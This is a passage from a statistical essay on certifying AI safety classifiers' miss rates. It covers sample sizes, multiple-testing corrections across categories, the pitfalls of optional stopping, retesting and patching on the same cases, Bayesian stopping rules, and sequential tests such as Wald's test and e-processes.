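As Bayizere's figures suggest, the required number of cases depends heavily on the gap between the true rate and the target. *Available Guardrails* gives a starker example, in which fifty groups are certified together against a 10 percent limit on the error rate, with 80 percent power for each. Each group needs 450 cases if the true error rate is 5 percent and 13,407 if it is 9 percent. The gap is a fifth as large at 9 percent, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, this alone raises the requirement about 25-fold. The greater variance at 9 percent accounts for most of the remaining increase.

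The same happens at stricter targets. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.09 percent would need roughly 600,000 cases to have an 80 percent chance of being certified at 0.1 percent. Improving the classifier usually takes less work than enlarging the test. Cutting the true rate from half the target to a tenth of it reduces the test from 19,439 cases to 4,742. Lowering the classifier's threshold can achieve the same reduction, but it increases false alarms.

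*Available Guardrails* certifies an upper limit on the share of errors among the answers that its systems are confident enough to give. In its content moderation experiment, the sample contains only comments that the classifier predicted to be toxic, so the certificate limits the share of blocks that were unjustified. It does not limit the miss rate, because toxic comments that the classifier labelled harmless never enter the sample. The same binomial arithmetic applies to a safety classifier's miss rate, but the sample must then consist of harmful cases, whether or not the classifier flagged them.

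### Separate certificates for categories and languages

An overall miss rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train system that must miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people at a hundredth of that rate and dark-skinned people at twice it, so with equal numbers of each, the average is about equal to the limit. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) found a real case in software that suppresses false alarms in intensive care. The overall risk of unsafe suppression stayed within the permitted 5 percent every time. But for the roughly 6 percent of alarms that lacked a usable pulse signal, the risk was 7.5 percent, 2.6 times as high as when all signals were present.

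A developer might want a separate certificate for each harm category or language, but each one adds another chance of error. If the failure rates in ten categories are all just above the target, ten independent tests at an α of 5 percent will produce at least one false certificate about 40 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of certificates, *J*, and runs each test at α/J. The probability of any false certificate is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it stays within α even if the tests are not independent.

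With the correction, the number of cases needed per group grows only slowly as groups are added. For the 10 percent limit and 5 percent true error rate above, *Available Guardrails* calculates that a single group needs 179 cases, while each group needs 287 if there are five groups, 450 if there are fifty and 600 if there are five hundred. With fifty groups, each needs about two and a half times as many cases as a single group would, and because every group needs its own sample, the total rises from 179 to 22,500. For a 0.1 percent target and ten categories, a test with no failures needs 5,296 cases in each category, or 52,960 in total, compared with 2,995 for one certificate covering all harmful requests.

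Requiring a pass in all ten categories also makes a good classifier less likely to pass. If its miss rate is a tenth of the target in every category, it passes each of those zero-miss tests 59 percent of the time, but passes all ten only about once in 200 attempts. Allowing up to four misses in 12,590 cases per category raises the chance of passing all ten to 91 percent, but increases the total to about 126,000 cases.

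In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Böhm and colleagues (2026) compared procedures with and without the correction on a set of science questions. Neither exceeded its error limit in 500 trials, but the corrected one answered 48 percent of questions and the uncorrected one 58 percent. The correction protects against the worst case, in which many groups have error rates near the limit, but it makes the procedure stricter even when few groups do. Without it, however, a developer loses the guarantee that all the certificates hold at the same time.

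There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- **One joint certificate.** If the developer claims only that every category meets the target, and gives up the claim when any category fails its test, each test can use the full α. The joint claim is false only if some category exceeds the target, and that category has at most an α chance of passing. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) uses this rule for a system that checks surgical videos, with groups defined by equipment vendor and country. For ten categories, three misses allowed in 7,752 cases each gives a 92 percent chance of passing all ten, with about 77,500 cases in total.
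- **A fixed order.** The developer lists the categories in advance, tests each at the full α and stops at the first failure. A false certificate requires the first category on the list that exceeds the target to pass, which happens with probability at most α. The disadvantage is that an early failure rules out certificates for every category after it.
- **An unequal split of α.** The shares need only be fixed in advance and add up to at most α, so a category with a narrow margin can get more. In simulations with the true error rates known, *Available Guardrails* found that the best split increased the share of traffic under certificate by 3.8 percentage points on average. With estimated rates, the gain was 1.1 points.

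The developer should also set the number of cases in each category directly, because a draw from all harmful traffic may contain too few of some categories. *Available Guardrails* gives an example in which a group makes up half of the traffic and needs 29 clean cases. A draw of 58 contains 29 from the group on average, but at least 29 only about 55 percent of the time. A separate certificate may not be feasible for very small groups. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* suggests not suppressing alarms in such a group, and calls this a policy decision rather than a statistical one. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be to block every request in a language with too few test cases.

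Bonferroni requires fewer extra test cases when a developer compares several versions of a classifier, because all of them can use the same cases. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) turn a general language model into a safety classifier by writing instructions for it. They fix a set of candidate instructions, test each one's miss rate at a significance level of α divided by the number of candidates, and choose the certified candidate that lets through the largest number of harmless requests. If none passes, they issue no certificate. With twenty candidates and a target miss rate of 0.1 percent, the minimum number of cases needed to certify a candidate with no misses rises from 2,995 to 5,989.

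### How many certificates are wrong

The share of certificates that are wrong depends on the test's power, α, and which classifiers developers submit. Suppose half the candidates are bad, with failure rates just above the target, and half are good, with failure rates at half the target. The 2,995-case test certifies 5 percent of the bad classifiers and 22 percent of the good ones, so about 18 percent of its certificates are wrong. The 19,439-case test also certifies 5 percent of the bad classifiers, but it certifies 82 percent of the good ones, so only 6 percent of its certificates are wrong.

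Kaur makes the same comparison in terms of odds. A clean test multiplies the odds that a classifier's failure rate is at the target rather than half the target by [(1 − p0)/(1 − p0/2)]ⁿ. For a 0.1 percent target, reducing those odds tenfold takes 4,602 clean cases, and reducing them a hundredfold takes 9,204. Kaur derives the required reduction from how bad each mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds must fall a hundredfold. But a classifier at half the target has only a 1 percent chance of getting through 9,204 cases without a miss, so a regulator who required a clean test of that size would have very strong evidence for the classifiers that passed but would reject nearly all those at half the target.

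*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) gives a general limit on the share of certificates that are wrong. If a procedure issues wrong certificates in at most a fraction α of runs, and issues certificates of any kind in a fraction *F* of runs, then at most α/*F* of its certificates are wrong. In the example with two kinds of candidate, the 2,995-case test issues a certificate in about 14 percent of runs, so the limit is 37 percent. The actual share is half that because only half the candidates fail the target. When *F* is no larger than α, every certificate could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

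Balaji studied programs that score a language model's written reasoning and accept answers that score above a threshold, so these certificates also concern errors among accepted outputs. The procedure tests up to twenty thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, and α is 10 percent. Balaji simulated it with known error rates, drawing 20,000 sets of labelled cases for each setting. In a favourable setting, the procedure issued a certificate in 56 percent of draws, and 0.3 percent of those certificates were wrong. In one harder setting, it issued a certificate in about 0.5 percent of draws, and 52 percent of those were wrong. In another, it issued one in about 0.4 percent of draws, and 69 percent of those were wrong. Wrong certificates never made up more than 0.3 percent of all draws, far below the 10 percent that α permits.

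Low power was also common on real data. Balaji tested 21 combinations of model and scoring method on school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 labelled problems for each model. When the error limit was three-quarters of the model's ordinary error rate, 15 of the 21 combinations produced a certificate in at most 10 percent of draws. At that rate, the guarantee does not limit the share of certificates that are wrong. Testing thresholds in a fixed order, starting where a certificate was realistically possible, reduced the number of such combinations from 15 to 4.

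A wrongly certified classifier may be only slightly over the limit. In seven of Balaji's eight simulated settings, the true error rate behind a typical wrong certificate was only 4 to 12 percent above the limit, so with a 10 percent limit the true rate would be about 10.4 to 11.2 percent. The eighth setting produced only two certificates, both wrong, with true error rates more than 50 percent above the limit. A fixed test of a safety classifier is similarly good at catching large failures, since a classifier whose miss rate is twice the target passes the 2,995-case test only about once in 400 attempts. Balaji recommends publishing how often a procedure issues a certificate. For a fixed test, readers can calculate the chance of passing at any true miss rate if the developer publishes *n* and *k*.

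## Stopping, extending and repeating a test after seeing results

Those calculations assume a test fixed in advance, but many tests aren't. A developer whose classifier misses one of 299 cases may be tempted to run another 174, since a test planned with 473 cases would have allowed one miss. Optional stopping means deciding when to end or extend a test based on the results so far. How much it adds to the risk of a false certificate depends on what the tester does after a miss.

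### Extending after a miss

Suppose a tester certifies the classifier if it catches all of the first 299 cases. If it misses any, the tester extends the test to 473 cases and allows one miss in total, then to 628 and allows two. Each of these three tests is valid at the 5 percent level on its own.

A borderline classifier, with a true miss rate of exactly 1 percent, has a 4.95 percent chance of passing at 299 cases. It can also pass at 473 by missing exactly one of the first 299 (probability 15.0 percent) and then catching all of the next 174 (17.4 percent). The product of these probabilities adds 2.6 percentage points, bringing the total chance of passing to 7.6 percent. To pass at 628, it must reach 473 cases with exactly two misses and no certificate (8.5 percent), then catch all of the next 155 (21.1 percent). That adds 1.8 percentage points and brings the total to 9.3 percent. The table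 includes a fourth look at the results.

| Cases so far | Misses allowed | Certified by now, true rate 1% | Certified by now, true rate 2% | Certified by now, true rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 0.24% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% | 0.28% | 93% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% | 0.29% | 98% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% | 0.30% | 99% |

The last column shows why repeated looks are appealing. With three looks, a classifier whose failure rate is a tenth of the target passes 98 percent of the time and needs about 355 cases on average. A fixed test of 628 cases would pass it about as often. The three looks therefore save over 40 percent of the cases on average, but they nearly double the risk of certifying a borderline classifier. Sequential tests avoid the extra risk by setting stricter limits at each look, and they keep much of the saving.

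Extensions barely increase the chance that a classifier with twice the target failure rate passes, so they mainly help classifiers just above the target. This is still a problem for a regulator who relies on the stated 5 percent, because that figure was supposed to limit how often those classifiers pass.

### Why unlimited looks end in a certificate

If the tester keeps adding cases and rechecking the result, a borderline classifier is certain to pass eventually. After *n* cases it has *n* × *p0* misses on average, with a standard deviation of √(n p0(1 − p0)). In a large test, the fixed-sample bound certifies it whenever the number of misses is at least about 1.645 standard deviations below that average. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running counts stray from their average, the number of misses will at some point be below average by more than any fixed number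 of standard deviations.

A less technical argument gives the same answer. Suppose a classifier whose true failure rate is exactly at the target has failed the test after *n* cases, and the tester waits until there are 100 times as many before checking again. The old results now make up 1 percent of the data, so the new check is almost a fresh test, with a chance of passing close to 5 percent. If the tester keeps extending the test this way without limit, the classifier is certain to pass eventually. For a classifier slightly above the target, the probability of ever passing is a little below one, and it approaches one as the true rate approaches the target.

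The false positive rate rises slowly with repeated looks, but it can become high if a tester checks after every batch. Patra and Jha simulated studies comparing two groups with no real difference, with 100 looks at the data in each study. Stopping at the first look with an unadjusted *p*-value below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6 percent of studies. An anytime-valid procedure, which keeps its error guarantee whenever the tester stops, produced a false positive in 2.2 percent.

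### Stopping early to declare failure

Stopping a test early to fail the classifier cannot raise the probability of a false certificate, because it adds no new way to pass. If the rule allows no misses, the first miss decides the result, and the tester can skip the remaining cases. Stopping before failure is certain can fail good classifiers that would have passed, which reduces the test's power but does not weaken the guarantee.

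If a test with a limit of 299 cases stops at the first miss, it lasts 95 cases on average for a borderline classifier and about 20 for one that misses 5 percent of harmful requests. The failure has to be final, though, because starting again after a miss is rerunning the test.

A test that ended at a miss also gives a poor estimate of the miss rate. If a tester runs cases until the first miss and reports one divided by the number of cases, the reported rate will average about 4.7 percent for a classifier whose true miss rate is 1 percent.

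### Rerunning until a suite is clean

Some testers draw a new suite of cases each time a classifier fails and keep going until one suite has no misses. Each suite gives a borderline classifier another 5 percent chance of passing, so ten attempts carry about a 40 percent risk of a false certificate, the same as uncorrected tests of ten categories. Three attempts carry a 14 percent risk, compared with 9.3 percent for checking one growing test three times, because rerunning discards the earlier misses.

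Counting the discarded results would usually have prevented certification. If the tenth suite is the first clean one, the tester has run 2,990 cases and typically seen about 28 misses, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the pooled failure rate at about 1.3 percent. A reader who sees only the last suite can't distinguish this from an honest test, because both show 299 cases and no misses.

A developer who wants up to ten attempts can divide α by ten in advance. Each suite then needs 528 clean cases for a 1 percent target. The developer should also publish the number of attempts, since readers can't determine it from the final data.

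### Patching the classifier and retesting on the same cases

Extending or rerunning a test weakens the bound by an amount that a tester can calculate, but patching the classifier and retesting it on the same cases can make the bound meaningless. Suppose a classifier with a true miss rate of 1 percent misses three of 299 prompts, and the developer adds those three prompts, word for word, to a list of blocked text. The patched classifier is certain to pass a retest on the same 299 prompts, even though its true miss rate has hardly changed. Retraining on the missed prompts may lower the true miss rate, but the old test set cannot measure by how much, because the developer has fitted the classifier to it.

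This can happen even if the developer never sees the missed prompts. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who learned only whether each change had passed. Four of the six authors worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which was considering how to let makers of medical software update their products. In the simulation, the original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on one test set of 100 cases, kept those that passed at a 10 percent significance level, and used each result to choose the next change.

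At least one inferior modification passed in 75 percent of the 400 runs. The measure was the AUC, which describes how well a model's scores separate two classes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. By the last change, the tests indicated an improvement of at least 0.02, but the true AUC had dropped by 0.025 on average. This developer was deliberately trying to overfit, so the 75 percent describes an unusually bad case.

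If the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" after each test, dividing α by the number of versions that could be tested corrects for the repeated testing. Each version can depend on the earlier results, so *T* tests can involve up to 2ᵀ − 1 different versions across all possible sequences of results. For ten tests there are 1,023 versions, and a 1 percent target then requires 988 clean cases instead of 299. A developer who stops at the first pass needs only 528, because each later version is tested only if all earlier ones failed, which leaves ten possible versions. Neither figure is valid if the developer also sees which prompts the classifier missed.

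Feng and colleagues consider the full correction too strict, because most updates resemble one another and many are real improvements. When a change is approved, their alternative passes its share of α on to later tests. It also accounts for the similarity between versions. In a simulation with 15 updates and 800 test cases, the simple correction approved two changes on average, and their best method approved 5.5.

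A model can also get gradually worse over many updates if each version only has to be not much worse than the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examines this drift, treating successive approvals as one continuing series of hypothesis tests. Testing every version of a safety classifier against the same *p0* prevents the losses from adding up unnoticed.

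### Choosing the best of several candidates

A developer may instead test several classifiers on the same cases and certify whichever does best. With twenty borderline candidates whose misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes all 299 cases is 64 percent. If all twenty miss exactly the same prompts, the chance is 5 percent, the same as for one candidate. Real candidates fall somewhere between, and the tester rarely knows where. Dividing α by the number of candidates, as Jawad and colleagues do, is valid however much their misses overlap.

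Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) explain in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that when people compare settings such as thresholds and safety filters, the one with the lowest observed error may rank first because of luck in the data.

Choosing thresholds after seeing the test scores can make a classifier look safer than it is. Suppose a developer has 300 harmful cases, 30 in each of ten equally common categories, and sets each category's threshold at the lowest score among its 30 cases. The classifier catches all 300. But the expected true miss rate in each category is 1 in 31, so the overall rate is about 3 percent and would exceed a 1 percent target almost every time. A single threshold for all the cases is different, because raising it can only add misses. Conformal methods use this property to set a threshold with a guarantee on the miss rate.

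The same bias affects scores on AI benchmarks. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied automatic searches for the best prompt, using eleven open-weight language models and questions in mathematics and law. They call the gap between the winning prompt's score and its performance on new questions the winner's curse. After the search ends and the shortlist of prompts is frozen, their remedy, SIREN, repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two, uses one half to weight the prompts, and scores the weighted mixture on the other half.

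The usual method, reporting the winner's score on the full pool, gave results 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above a common reference, depending on the subject and the search method. Across 176 comparisons of tuned and default prompts, the winner's score gave the right direction in 109 and SIREN in 167. These figures are biased in SIREN's favor because the reference uses SIREN's weighting rule. With the settings in the main experiments, a prompt that scores five points higher than another gets only about 5 percent more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average over the shortlist. Part of the gap between the winner's score and the reference therefore exists because the best prompt really is better than the average one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap partly reflects different reporting rules. In a controlled simulation, the winner's score overstated performance by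 more as the number of candidates grew.

### What a fresh holdout repairs

A fresh holdout is a set of cases that nobody has used to build, patch or choose the classifier. It removes the bias from patching and from picking the best of several versions. The developer freezes the classifier and its threshold before drawing the new cases from the target population. The frozen classifier has one true miss rate, and the number of misses in the new cases follows the binomial distribution. The ordinary requirement of 299 cases without a miss then applies, however many versions the developer tried.

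A holdout set can be used only once. If the classifier fails and the developer studies the misses, those cases become development data and the next version needs new ones. Repeated attempts are risky even with new cases. If ten inadequate versions are each tested on a new holdout set, and each has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is up to 40 percent. A developer could fairly reply that each version is a different classifier with its own certificate and its own 5 percent risk, but that doesn't justify rerunning the test on an unchanged classifier.

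### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesian statisticians think the tester's plan should not affect the conclusion. Suppose one tester planned 473 cases from the start, another extended the test after one miss in 299 cases, and both finished with one miss in 473. With a uniform prior, both get the same posterior, with a 95.1 percent probability that the miss rate is at most 1 percent. The decision to continue depended only on results already in the data, so it provides no further information about the classifier. This is the stopping rule principle, which *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) traces to George Barnard's work in the late 1940s.

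The principle is partly persuasive here. Suppose 1,000 classifiers apply in the same mix as before, half with miss rates just above a 1 percent target and half at 0.5 percent. Extending the 299-case test to 473 and 628 cases raises the number of bad classifiers certified from about 25 to 47, and of good ones from 112 to 234. The share of certificates that are wrong changes little, from 18 to 17 percent. Someone who holds one certificate may care mostly that it is no less trustworthy, but a regulator who wants to limit how many inadequate classifiers get through will care that the number of false certificates nearly doubles.

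### A stopping tool for AI evaluations

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the stopping rule principle to justify ending AI evaluations early. It introduces a program called optstop. An evaluation usually puts each question to a model several times, and optstop can stop repeating one question or end a whole task. After each batch of answers, it updates a Bayesian model of the success rate and computes a credible interval, a range that contains the rate with a stated posterior probability, by default 97 percent. It stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width or when more data barely narrows it.

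Pilditch tested the program on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 questions asked ten times. The evaluations ran to the end while the program recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the trials, and 81 percent on average. The shortened runs changed the average score by a mean of 0.6 percentage points and by 2.2 points at most.

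Stopping a test when the estimate is precise is safer than stopping when the result is favourable. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes Kruschke's simulations of up to 1,500 flips of a fair coin. Repeated significance testing would eventually have led to the false conclusion that the coin was unfair every time, but stopping only when the estimate was precise never did.

That protection depends on the true rate being near the middle of the range, where an interval's width depends little on whether the observed rate is high or low. When misses are rare, the width and the result are almost the same thing. If there are no misses and the interval starts at zero, its width equals its upper bound. Stopping when the interval is narrower than 1 percent then means stopping as soon as the classifier qualifies for a 1 percent certificate.

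The program has other features that make it unsuitable for certifying low miss rates, which was not its purpose:

- The default conclusions are precise to about 2.5 percentage points either way, far coarser than a target of 1 or 0.1 percent.
- Extra caution applies only when the measured success rate is below 1 percent. An evaluator who scores each catch as a success would never trigger it for a good classifier, and would have to score misses as successes instead.
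- For pass-or-fail scores, the model keeps each question's success rate between 0.25 and 99.75 percent. It therefore cannot represent a miss rate of 0.1 percent.
- In simulations with moderate differences between questions, intervals with a nominal 94 percent probability contained the true rate about 80 percent of the time.

The principle covers only part of the method, because it requires a prior fixed in advance, and for single questions optstop sets the prior from the answers seen so far. Pilditch acknowledges this and argues that the decisions that matter, those about whole tasks, use fixed priors.

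### When the guarantee survives

With a fixed prior, the data determine the posterior, but a 95 percent posterior probability is accurate across many classifiers only if their miss rates follow the prior. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) object that few Bayesians believe their priors in that sense. They describe a bet that anyone who believed the Jeffreys prior should accept, and report that most of the Bayesians they asked declined it, though all were willing to use that prior for testing. A uniform prior on the miss rate is no more believable, since it assigns a 50 percent probability to a classifier missing more than half of all harmful requests.

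They then simulated what happens when the prior is wrong. They tested whether a new fertiliser changed a crop's average height, using data generated from one plausible fixed effect instead of effects drawn from the prior. With a fixed sample size, the calculated odds were slightly off. When they sampled until the odds reached ten to one or the sample reached 25, the odds were considerably overstated in runs that stopped early.

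The 1,000 applicants show the same weakness if the tester keeps extending the tests without limit. Eventually all the classifiers at 0.5 percent and nearly all those just above 1 percent receive certificates, so about half the certificates are wrong. Yet under the uniform prior, each certified classifier had a posterior probability of at least 95 percent of meeting the target.

Some Bayesian methods limit false certificates even when the tester decides when to stop after seeing results. The Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, averaged over a prior within each. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) states that if a tester rejects the null hypothesis only when the Bayes factor against it reaches 1/α, or 20 for an α of 5 percent, the probability of ever rejecting it wrongly is at most α. The prior must be proper,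 meaning its total probability is 1.

De Heide and Grünwald note that this holds when the null hypothesis is a single value, such as a fair coin, but rarely when it covers a range. The null hypothesis for a certificate covers every miss rate above *p0*. Hendriksen and colleagues explain that the limit then generally applies only to the average over the prior. For example, a prior spread evenly from 1 to 100 percent puts only about a thousandth of its weight on miss rates between 1 and 1.1 percent, so the average could stay below 5 percent even if every classifier in that band received a certificate. Hendriksen and colleagues advise caution with such methods when the stakes are high.

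Designers of Bayesian clinical trials often handle this by adjusting the threshold until the error rate is acceptable. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026) redesigned a trial of hydrocortisone for septic shock, with uniform priors and several looks at the data. Keeping the false-positive rate at 2.5 percent required a posterior probability threshold of 98.9 percent at every look, compared with about 97.5 percent for a single final analysis.

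Choosing a different prior can also restore the guarantee. Hendriksen and colleagues describe later work by Grünwald and others showing that every prior on the alternative hypothesis has a matching prior on the null hypothesis that limits the error for every value the null hypothesis covers. For a miss rate, the matching prior puts all its weight on *p0*. Each miss lowers the Bayes factor in favour of certification, so classifiers with miss rates above *p0* are less likely to reach the threshold than a classifier exactly at *p0*.

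## Sequential tests that allow early stopping

Testers can stop early without raising the risk of a false certificate if they build the stopping rule into the test. But whatever the rule, they still need at least 2,995 cases without a miss to certify a 0.1 percent miss rate at 95 percent confidence.

Sequential testing saves cases when the test allows misses. A fixed test that allows two misses gives a classifier whose failure rate is a tenth of the target a 97 percent chance of passing, but it takes 6,294 cases even if the classifier never misses. In a sequential test, the tester decides after each case or batch whether to continue. The test can certify the same classifier after a little over 3,000 cases without a miss, and can run longer if there is one. It can also end sooner when a classifier is clearly failing.

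### Stopping when the result is settled

The simplest sequential design is a curtailed test, which is an ordinary fixed test that stops once the remaining cases can no longer change the result. In the 4,742-case test that allows one miss, the tester can stop at the second miss because the classifier has already failed. A curtailed test always reaches the same result as the full test, so it has the same power and the same risk of a false certificate.

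Nearly all the reduction in test cases comes from classifiers that fail. A borderline classifier, which misses exactly 0.1 percent, takes about 1,940 cases on average instead of 4,742, and one that misses 1 percent takes about 200. A classifier that misses 0.01 percent, a tenth of the target, still takes about 4,600 because a pass is not certain until the last or second-to-last case.

Stochastic curtailment is a looser rule that stops a test when the final result is likely but not yet certain. *Exact and Asymptotic Inference in Clinical Trials with Small Event Rates* (Heimann, Von Tress and Gasparini, 2014) applies it to a planned trial of an antibiotic against an eye infection that follows about 0.1 percent of cataract operations. The trial stops for success if, given the results so far, the final test would have at least a γ chance of succeeding, such as 80 percent, even if the drug had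 no effect. The final test then has to use a significance level of γα, which is four-fifths of the usual level α when γ is 80 percent. If the drug has no effect, at least 80 percent of the trials that stop this way would have succeeded anyway, so the total risk of a false success is at most α.

Stopping early once a borderline classifier would probably pass the remaining cases doesn't reduce the number of cases needed in a test that allows no misses. At a significance level of 4 percent, the full test needs 3,218 clean cases. If it stops when a borderline classifier has an 80 percent chance of passing the rest, it stops with 223 cases left, after 2,995. A full test at the 5 percent level needs the same number.

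### Sampling until a set number of misses

A tester can also fix the number of misses and let the number of cases vary. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed this design, now called inverse sampling, for estimating the frequency of rare blood cells. *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) explains that choosing a sensible fixed sample size requires a rough idea of the rate. If 20 percent of 1,000 counted cells are of one type, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, which is more precise than many purposes require. If only 1 percent are of that type, the standard error is 0.31 points, nearly a third of the rate itself.

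Counting until a set number of the rare cells have appeared gives about the same relative precision whatever their frequency. Haldane's *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945) proves that if the *m*th rare cell appears at cell *n*, then (m − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that frequency. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) builds on this design because no fixed sample size can guarantee a given relative accuracy for every possible rate. The cataract trial would also use it, ending after 94 infections, which Heimann and colleagues expect to take 100,000 to 120,000 patients.

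Inverse sampling gives the same certification thresholds as a fixed test. A tester who waits for the second miss can certify the classifier if that miss comes after case 4,742, which happens exactly when the first 4,742 cases contain at most one miss. Waiting beyond that case is therefore unnecessary, and it makes the test longest for the best classifiers. The second miss takes 20,000 cases on average for a classifier that misses 0.01 percent, but only 2,000 for one that misses 0.1 percent. Inverse sampling suits a developer who wants to measure the miss rate. Reaching a standard error of 10 percent of the rate takes about 100 misses, or 200,000 cases for a classifier at half the target.

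### Planned looks that share out α

Extending a test after a miss raises the risk of a false certificate because each look at the results gets the full 5 percent. A tester who plans the looks in advance can divide the 5 percent among them. Suppose the tester wants one look for a clean record and a later one that allows a single miss, with half of α for each:

- At the first look, a borderline classifier may have at most a 2.5 percent chance of a clean record, which requires 3,688 cases.
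- To pass at the second look, a classifier must have missed exactly one of those 3,688 cases and then none of the next 1,304. A borderline classifier does this 2.5 percent of the time, so the second look comes at 4,992 cases.

A separate one-miss test at the 2.5 percent level would need 5,570 cases at the second look. Accounting for the overlap between the two looks reduces this by 578 cases, because a classifier with no misses at the first look has already passed and cannot add to the risk at the second.

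A classifier whose failure rate is a tenth of the target passes both this two-look test and the fixed 4,742-case test about 92 percent of the time. If the tester also stops at a second miss, the two-look test takes about 3,930 cases on average, compared with 4,600 for the curtailed fixed test. Giving the first look four-fifths of α instead of half brings it forward to 3,218 cases but delays the second to 5,770.

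Clinical trials have used group-sequential designs since the 1970s, when Pocock and then O'Brien and Fleming published standard versions. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) notes that these designs control the error under a monitoring schedule set in advance. That guarantee does not cover unplanned extra looks at the data.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald, who also gave his name to the unreliable interval described earlier, devised a test that looks after every case. He set it out in 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It compares two specific miss rates, the target *p0* and a lower rate *p1* at which the classifier should usually pass. With *p0* at 0.1 percent, *p1* at 0.01 percent and a 5 percent probability for each kind of error, it works as follows:

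1. Start a running likelihood ratio at 1. The ratio measures how many times more probable the results are at 0.01 percent than at 0.1 percent.
2. After each clean case, multiply it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), or 0.9999/0.999, which is about 1.0009.
3. After each miss, multiply it by p1/p0, or 0.1.
4. Certify the classifier if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where β is the permitted probability of failing a classifier at *p1*. Here that is 0.95/0.05, or 19.
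5. Fail the classifier if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), here 1/19. Otherwise draw another case.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each clean case adds 0.0009005 to the logarithm of the ratio. Certification requires a total of ln 19, or 2.944, so 3,270 clean cases are enough if there are no misses. A miss subtracts 2.303, which takes about 2,557 more clean cases to make up. A classifier can therefore miss one case and still pass after 5,827 clean ones. If it misses two within roughly the first 1,850 cases, it fails.

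The table compares this test with the curtailed version of the 6,294-case test that allows two misses, which has similar error rates.

| True miss rate | Wald: chance of a certificate | Wald: average cases | Curtailed fixed test: chance of a certificate | Curtailed fixed test: average cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98% | 4,200 | 97% | 6,200 |
| 0.05% | 38% | 4,900 | 39% | 4,800 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2,500 | 5.0% | 2,900 |

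For the good classifier, Wald's test saves about a third of the cases. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that when the true failure rate is *p0* or *p1*, no test with error probabilities as low at both rates needs fewer cases on average. The proof does not cover rates in between, and at 0.05 percent the fixed test needs slightly fewer cases than Wald's test does on average.

The 5.1 percent in the last row is a real excess over the planned 5 percent. It arises because Wald's formulas assume that the ratio lands exactly on a threshold when the test ends. Each clean case raises the ratio so little that it ends very close to the upper threshold, but a miss can drop it far below the lower one. As a result, the test fails slightly fewer good classifiers than planned and certifies slightly more borderline ones. With an upper threshold of 19, the risk of a false certificate is at most 1/19, or about 5.3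 percent. Raising the threshold to 20 lowers the limit to exactly 5 percent but requires 57 more clean cases.

### From a likelihood ratio to an e-process

With the upper threshold at 20, the tester can also drop the lower threshold and stop at any convenient time. The likelihood ratio is then an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value at any stopping time is at most one if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here, that hypothesis is that the classifier's miss rate is at least *p0*.

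The proof takes a few lines. If the true miss rate is *p*, the next case multiplies the ratio on average by

(1 − p) × (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) + p × p1/p0 = 1 − (p − p0)(p0 − p1)/(p0(1 − p0)).

When *p* equals *p0*, the subtracted term is zero and the average multiplier is 1. When *p* is larger than *p0*, the term is positive because *p1* is below *p0*, so the average multiplier is less than 1. The ratio starts at 1 and is never negative, so its expected value cannot rise above 1 however many cases the tester draws. No stopping rule can raise the expected value above 1 either, because stopping freezes the ratio, and each further case would have left it the same or lower on average.

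Ville's inequality limits the risk of a false certificate. If the hypothesis under test is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches a level *c* is at most 1/*c* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026, *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*). Suppose a tester always stops when the e-process reaches 20. If more than one run in twenty reached 20, those runs alone would push the average above 1, which can't happen if the hypothesis is true. Certifying when the ratio reaches 1/α therefore keeps the risk within α, however often the tester checks the ratio and however long testing continues.

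The limit is nearly tight here, because the ratio rises in tiny steps and hardly overshoots 20. A borderline classifier has a 3.6 percent chance of reaching 20 with no misses and another 0.9 percent chance with one. Longer runs with more misses account for the remaining half a percentage point or so. In effect, an e-process spreads α over an unlimited number of looks.

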